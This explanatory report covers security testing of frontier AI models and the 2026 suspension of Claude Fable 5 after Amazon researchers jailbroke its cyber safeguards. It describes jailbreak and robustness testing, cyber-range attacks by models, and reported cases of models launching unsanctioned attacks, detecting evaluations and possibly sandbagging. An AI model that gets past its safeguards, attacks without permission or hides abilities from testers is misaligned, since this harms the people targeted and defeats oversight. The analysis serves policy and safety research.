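# Standard Security Tests for Frontier AI Models and Case-by-Case Negotiation with Regulators

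## Frontier models, their safeguards and the bodies that test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them, mostly for work like programming, writing and research. But a model that can find security flaws for a program's owner to fix can also find them for an attacker to exploit. Governments therefore want to know whether a new model is secure enough to release.

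A government can publish one test with a pass mark and apply it to every developer, or it can negotiate with each company over what that company must do, one model or one incident at a time. In 2026 governments mostly negotiated. The best-known case is the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which began in June after the US government imposed export controls. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that the government imposed the controls because of a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

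### One model, two versions

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained neural network, which consists of its design and a very large set of numbers called weights. The system is what a company builds around the model, including the user interface and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems, and the risks differ from one system to the next.

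Who holds the weights also matters. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers and have no access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them without the company's filters.

Two systems built on the same model can have very different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic split the release because much of the work in these fields is dual use, meaning that a security professional and a criminal may need the same answer to the same question.

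Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which the company gave Mythos 5.1 a collection of known crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. With safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, though a real attack would be harder because the set-up left out some of the browser's normal defences. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but its safeguards fired consistently across the company's cyber tests, and on most interfaces a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives its users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would.

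That conclusion is only as reliable as the safeguards, because someone who gets past them has something close to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair, which again share one underlying model, so the same applies to them. Organisations now apply for the less guarded version through verification programmes.

### The layers of protection, and what a jailbreak does

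Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards: safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring.

Safety training changes the model itself so that it tends to decline dangerous requests, but this tendency can weaken from one version to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Adding written safety instructions, as the company does on its own chat site, improved its answers.

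Classifiers, which are separate from that training, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. For cyber requests, Fable 5.1 uses two stages. First, a probe, a detector attached to the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses the conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. This presumably saves money, since running a second language model on every message would be expensive.

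Deciding which requests to block is harder than detecting them. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four bands. The prohibited band includes ransomware and sabotage of water or power supplies. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits, and low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems. The benign band includes log analysis and secure coding. The company blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones as a safety margin.

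That margin leads to false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, but most questions about biology or chemistry went to the older model whatever their purpose. If a test counts only successful attacks, any developer can improve its result by blocking more requests, and a model that answered nothing would get the top score.

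Access checks are needed because a classifier cannot always tell legitimate requests from criminal ones by their text alone. Companies hire specialists to break into their own networks, and a specialist's requests may look just like a criminal's. The developer therefore has to vet the person or organisation to establish who is asking and with whose permission.

Monitoring works after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar strength for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to spot attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests.

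Jailbreaks mainly attack the training and the classifiers. Many unlock only one minor thing. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of dangerous requests, although testers disagree about how wide the range must be. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. If that is right, regulators cannot ask for a model that nobody can jailbreak and have to say how much resistance is enough.

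### Four things "security" can mean

People use the word for at least four different properties, and a company and a government can easily shift from one meaning to another in a discussion.

Testers measure a model's capability, or what it can do, with the safeguards off because they want to know how much harm could result if every protection failed. The Firefox result is a capability result. Defenders want Mythos for its capability, so a high score is not a defect in itself.

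How well the safeguards resist misuse is a separate property, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists safeguards as their own area, alongside cyber security and biology. Two measurements of safeguards are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of known harmful examples that the classifiers flag, and Fable 5.1 reached the top of Anthropic's scale for it. Robustness is how well the safeguards hold up when an attacker keeps trying, and a safeguard with perfect coverage could still fail after hundreds of attempts. Anthropic tests robustness by setting an AI attacker against the guarded model with a limit of 400 calls. The attacker can tell when the safeguards have blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try another route.

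The severity of a particular jailbreak depends partly on what other models can do. An attacker gains little if many widely available models will already do what the jailbreak unlocks, but the flaw is serious if no other model can. In July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a given jailbreak is, and published its own draft. So when the US government acted against Fable 5 over a reported flaw, the government and Anthropic had no common scale for rating its severity.

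The last meaning is how well the developer protects the model itself, above all the weights. Hurel and colleagues list model theft and jailbreaks as separate risks among seven. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, access checks and monitoring, which all run on the developer's side. The copy keeps only the safety training, which the thief can try to train away. Testing adds to the risk of a leak. Outside testers can run some tests by sending requests and reading the answers, but others require access to the model's internals, and each extra degree of access creates another way for the model to leak. Hurel and colleagues describe developers who restrict access for that reason, leaving evaluators without the information they need.

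None of the four can replace the others. A company with excellent safeguards may store its weights carelessly, and a weak model with no safeguards may be safer to release than a strong model with good safeguards.

### Who does the testing

The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the agency now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and testing for abilities that may threaten national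 security, such as those involving cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its leadership was unsettled that autumn. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. Besides misuse by people, the institute studies models' own conduct, which falls outside the four kinds of security above. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried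 out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is a regulator, while the American and British bodies mainly test models.

### A standard and a negotiation

A standardised criterion has a test, conditions, a measure and a pass mark that are fixed in advance and are the same for everyone. The US federal standard for frontal car crashes, for example, has all four, and a jailbreak test would need its own version of each.

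| Part | US frontal crash standard | Counterpart in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The car hits a rigid wall head-on | Attackers seek help with a set list of dangerous tasks |
| Conditions | Up to 35 miles per hour, with a belted dummy of standard size | Which version of the model, how many attempts, how much time and skill |
| Measure | A head injury score, calculated from how sharply the dummy's head accelerates | Attack success rate, the share of tasks on which attackers obtain usable help |
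| Pass mark | A score of 700 or less | A maximum rate, on which nobody has yet agreed |

A standard crash test needs all of its parts. If each carmaker chose its own test, one might crash its car into a wall and another might drop a weight on the roof. If they all used the wall but chose their own speeds, a car tested at 20 miles per hour would face about a third of the energy of a car tested at 35, because energy rises with the square of speed. Without a common measure, one carmaker might report head injuries and another the depth of the dent. If only the pass mark were missing, buyers could still rank the cars, but officials could not say which ones may go on sale.

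Much of what AI developers publish about their security tests is incomplete. For example, "No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" includes the result and the time spent, but not how skilled the attackers were, what counted as universal, or whether 1,000 hours is a lot. Another company could report only 500 hours, tested under stricter rules, and have better safeguards.

Jailbreak tests differ from tests of a wall because attackers learn, so the tests need new attacks from time to time. A developer that knew the prompts in advance could also train its classifiers on them. A workable standard would probably publish the procedure and the pass mark but keep the prompts secret.

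In a negotiation, officials and one company settle some or all of the four parts between themselves. CAISI's testing agreements came about company by company. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Negotiated terms can change when the government changes. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

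Talks can still produce good results. According to CEPA, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. Officials can start such talks the day a new danger appears, rather than wait years for a standards committee, and can draw on secret intelligence that they could never include in a public test. But the GPT-5 case does not give the next developer a rule to follow. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether three unfixed vulnerabilities would have delayed the release, or whether a different company would have been treated the same way.

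Governments can also standardize some parts of testing and negotiate the rest. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, which is how much more a user can do with a model than with the tools already available. If developers used the same methods, officials could compare results across companies, but they would still have to decide what result is good enough.

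## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version. Until then, only about 200 organisations had been able to use a Mythos model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SC Media. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

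### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) describes what followed in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a previously scheduled call on an unrelated topic. They encouraged him to take the matter to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. According to Nolan, he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not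 just Anthropic's.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Politico reported three phone calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to persuade officials that the bypass was not a real jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). He did not persuade them, and the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users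 had lost access to Fable 5.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

On paper, the order applied only to foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle as well as a customer in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff.

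The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Export rules suit a maker of machine tools, which knows its customers and ships to a few at a time, but they fit badly with an online service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) described developers finding automated work frozen halfway through and companies hurrying to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

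The order's legal basis was unclear even to members of Congress. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick about it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, by which the department notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. They thought Lutnick had used a provision on technology that may end up with a foreign military intelligence service, and they asked what facts supported a finding of that risk. They also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before officials control something as an emerging technology.

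### The government's case

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. He described it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He wrote that the company had put its consumer product before safety, although it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. In his view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon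 can hardly be minor.

Much of this argument rests on what Anthropic had said about its own model. The company had repeatedly described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If an outside team can get past some of those safeguards within days, officials have reason to ask what a determined attacker could do in a month. Amazon's report did not show this, since it covered only what the researchers tried. Unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid, a pause could be reversed. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

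Semafor reported that the White House also acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, access that might let the group copy the model's abilities. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak. If the suspicion played a part, some of the government's concern was about who had access to Mythos, which fixing Fable's safeguards could not have resolved.

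### The case against the order

Anthropic responded on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the order did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak during testing before launch, in which the US government had taken part.

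Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a precedent that would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such jailbreaks. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later explained that the safeguards had been blocking such harmless work because it had given Fable 5's classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets a user only into that margin, while a more serious one reaches harmful abilities. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. This defence is reasonable, but in making it Anthropic concedes that the safeguard failed to block something it was meant to block. The defence also relies on Anthropic's own judgement of where the margin ends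 and the real danger starts.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, was the best-informed outside critic. Anthropic had privately shown her the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several manual steps. She argued that people who defend software need this kind of help every day, and that removing it would make the model worse at defence while attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models.

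More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking for the ban to end, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that they argued Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter is weaker evidence about this particular jailbreak than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris, who signed it, believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and said the other signatories had not. The others were supporting a general view of AI and cyber defence, and Moussouris had read the paper at the invitation of Anthropic, whose model had been suspended.

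An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's invitation to her might have inflamed tensions, as Kahn (2026) recounted in Fortune. Anthropic and the administration were already fighting over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any link between that fight and the export order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export limits, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about its motives. A published test would not have ended the hostility, but Sacks could have cited it to support his denial.

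### Which other models could do the same

The factual question in the dispute was whether Fable 5 had given the Amazon researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same work and published the results on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that many less capable models, three of which it named, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, and it named eight of them.

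| Model | Developer | Identified the same vulnerabilities | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
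| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a strong interest in confirming the claim. It did not publish how many attempts each model needed, how much help the testers gave, or how many vulnerabilities there were. If Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the exploit once in fifty tries and Fable 5 wrote it every time, both would count as a "yes". Still, the claim is specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check, and it is consistent with Moussouris's statements and the open letter.

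The government does not appear to have published any results to compare with it. The House members had asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what those evaluations had found. They requested a reply by 26 June. Officials' comments came through the press. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, but it is unclear how anyone measured that bar.

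Even if every entry in the table is right, the comparison does not fully answer the officials' concern. It shows that this bypass gave little or no capability gain on these flaws, but not what it would have yielded on unfamiliar code, where Mythos is much stronger than Haiku. Anthropic was judging the severity of one jailbreak, while the officials seem to have been judging the capability behind the safeguards. Settling the disagreement would have required trying the bypass on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it did not describe such an experiment.

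### Talks, partial approval and return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in the week of 15 June. One meeting included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates national cyber policy. The government wanted assurance that the model would not be used to harm Americans, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. No developer of a general-purpose model could honestly give that assurance in full, and there is no way to measure it.

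Alongside these meetings, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to Bloomberg's sources in a story that Fortune (2026) carried. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns.

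On Friday 26 June, Lutnick partly relented in a letter to Brown, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The approval also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching someone other than the approved recipient, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time and the licence terms if circumstances changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreaking concerns.

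Oddly, the version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Lutnick's letter left the restrictions on the guarded version in place. That order is better explained by a concern about who the users were, since the government could vet a hundred institutions but not the public, than by a flaw in Fable's safeguards that exposed only routine defensive work.

On 27 June, Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, although other agencies had already decided that it could safely return. The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after it had gone offline. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He credited the work with bringing the government into alignment and strengthening American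 leadership in AI, neither of which is a security result.

### The terms of the settlement

The most concrete part of the settlement was the new classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not variations on it, and Anthropic did not publish the number or kind of attempts behind it. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first, at least for this technique, and right about the second. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more.

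Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic named as one of three able to identify the same vulnerabilities. For the behaviour in Amazon's report, the repair may therefore have done little to reduce the help a user can get from Anthropic. The repair is more useful for preventing whatever else Fable 5 might have done by the same route.

CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's announcement rather than a CAISI report. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its judgement cannot explain why the government shut the model down in June and approved it two and a half weeks later.

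Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff on hand during testing.
- The company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share new safeguards so that the government can test them.
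- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Lutnick's letter reportedly recorded similar promises, including one to notify the government of malicious activity. Meanwhile, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

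The government had not published any of these terms as criteria when it acted. The closest was Sacks's statement on 13 June that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He did not say how thorough the patch had to be, who would test it, or how many harmless requests Anthropic could block in the process. The 99% figure appeared only when the case was over, and nobody has said whether 95% would have been enough. The commitments mostly concern future models, so they cannot have shown that this one was safe. Another developer with a similar jailbreak could not learn from the public record what it would have to do to stay online.

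### Whether other companies faced the same order

No other company is known to have received an export order for the behaviour that Amazon reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 stayed available throughout, although Anthropic found that both could match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities and the exploit. OpenAI's Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as having similar abilities to find and patch flaws, also stayed available. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models either. An official's explanation was that only Mythos exceeded the bar. That could justify treating Fable 5 differently because of the capabilities behind its safeguards but, if Anthropic's comparison is right, not because of what the Amazon researchers obtained.

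OpenAI did face restrictions on a newer model, GPT-5.6, but for different reasons and in a different form. When it introduced the model on 26 June, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Reports linked the request to general concerns about the model's cyber abilities, not to a discovered jailbreak. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The company complied, and said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

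OpenAI thus lost weeks of sales on a model that the public had never used, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers already relied on. After further meetings and testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington in case officials had more questions.

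## Measuring what a model can do that existing tools cannot

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, and they argued about it only after the model was in public use. A uniform test would measure this before a model's release, with its safeguards off.

The test has to measure both the model's raw ability and its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with experts, programs and older models.

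### Building a test: the Zero Energy range

Testers start with a threat, meaning a kind of attacker and the harm that attacker wants to do, and then find a task that resembles it. Many early cyber tests used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into one small system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved away from these puzzles because they are unrealistic and fairly simple, and poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders use. A model could solve many of them and still fail in a company's network, where an attacker has to link many small steps.

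UK AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from the hardest.

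Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The institute built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months.

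Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. That makes it more realistic but makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

Next, the testers give the model tools and a budget. In Zero Energy, each model got a Linux machine equipped for security work and a connection to the network, but no login for the network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone, and the testers gave it no further guidance. The budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute found that models kept making progress as the budget rose to 100 million tokens, the most it tried, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester also states the budget.

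The models' safeguards were off. The results were lopsided:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved runs | No solved runs |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but if the model's true success rate were 78%, it would solve twelve in a row only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher. Besides running known attacks, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

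### How far the result reaches

The institute published a long list of the range's limits. The machines had automated protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to alerts. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly on the virtual machines, and the software had no patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations now depend on the cloud.

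A more important problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. These runs therefore don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed every time.

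However, the institute noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could all improve the results. So the score overstates what the models would do against an alert, fully patched company but understates what they would do for a skilled attacker, and nobody knows by how much.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that Irregular did not see it succeed against "fully hardened" ones. UK AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the testers attacked different systems. A regulator could not write the word into a rule and expect consistent results. OpenAI already uses the word in its "Critical"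 cyber threshold, which a model can reach by carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. UK AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

Irregular's figures also show how a test becomes less useful as models improve. On its shorter challenges in simulated network attack, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, but on Zero Energy they scored 100% and zero. The shorter challenges could not show how far apart the models were because both scored at or near the maximum. Zero Energy now has the same problem, since it cannot show which of the two Astra models could break into something harder. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A uniform test for cyber capability would need a supply of new ranges, and this one took five months to build and was beaten the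 first time the institute used it.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Breaking into a network proves that a model can do it, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may be incapable or the testers may not have drawn out what it can do. Testers call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and weak elicitation is probably the most common reason for a misleadingly low score.

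The defence contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished the task, which suggested that it was far more capable than the others. Then a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, closed the gap, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. The original ranking had measured each model together with its harness. If a regulator had used that ranking to restrict Mythos alone, an attacker could have got round the restriction by improving the harness on another model.

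Elicitation is hard to standardise because the same harness can suit one model and handicap another. If each developer supplies its own, a company that wants a low score has a reason to supply a poor one. A common test could run every model twice, once with a fixed public harness and once with the best one the tester or developer can build, and use the higher score. That would cost more, and the tester would need a way to check that the developer had tried to build a good harness.

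A budget in tokens can mislead too. The Decoder reported UK AISI figures showing that a test of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker with $85 could run the DeepSeek model 71 times. If one run in 50 succeeded, ten test runs would probably all fail, but the attacker would probably get in at least once. Testers could set the limit in dollars instead, although prices change quickly.

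Short access periods cause similar errors. According to Constantin, UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. That was long enough for a model that typically needed 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after one day would have scored at least half of its successes as failures. As models become able to work on one problem for longer, a fixed testing period will reveal less of what they can do.

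A model may also recognise that it is in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and the study did not show them using this knowledge to hide an ability. But a model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each, and a tester would then be measuring only its behaviour in tests.

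Making tests more realistic should help, but it also creates risks. To learn what models can do, UK AISI runs some tests with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in one of these tests, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. A regulator would want to know whether the newer models attacked less because they are safer or because they recognised the test.

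A model could also fail a capability test on purpose. One check is to train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, since a hidden ability should come back faster than a new one could develop. This requires deeper access that some developers restrict.

### From raw ability to capability gain

Suppose 40 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with a model's help. If 38 of them would have managed it with a search engine, blocking the model's release stops two. If only three would have managed it, blocking the release stops 37. The raw score is 40 in both cases, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release can affect only the difference between that score and the score with a search engine.

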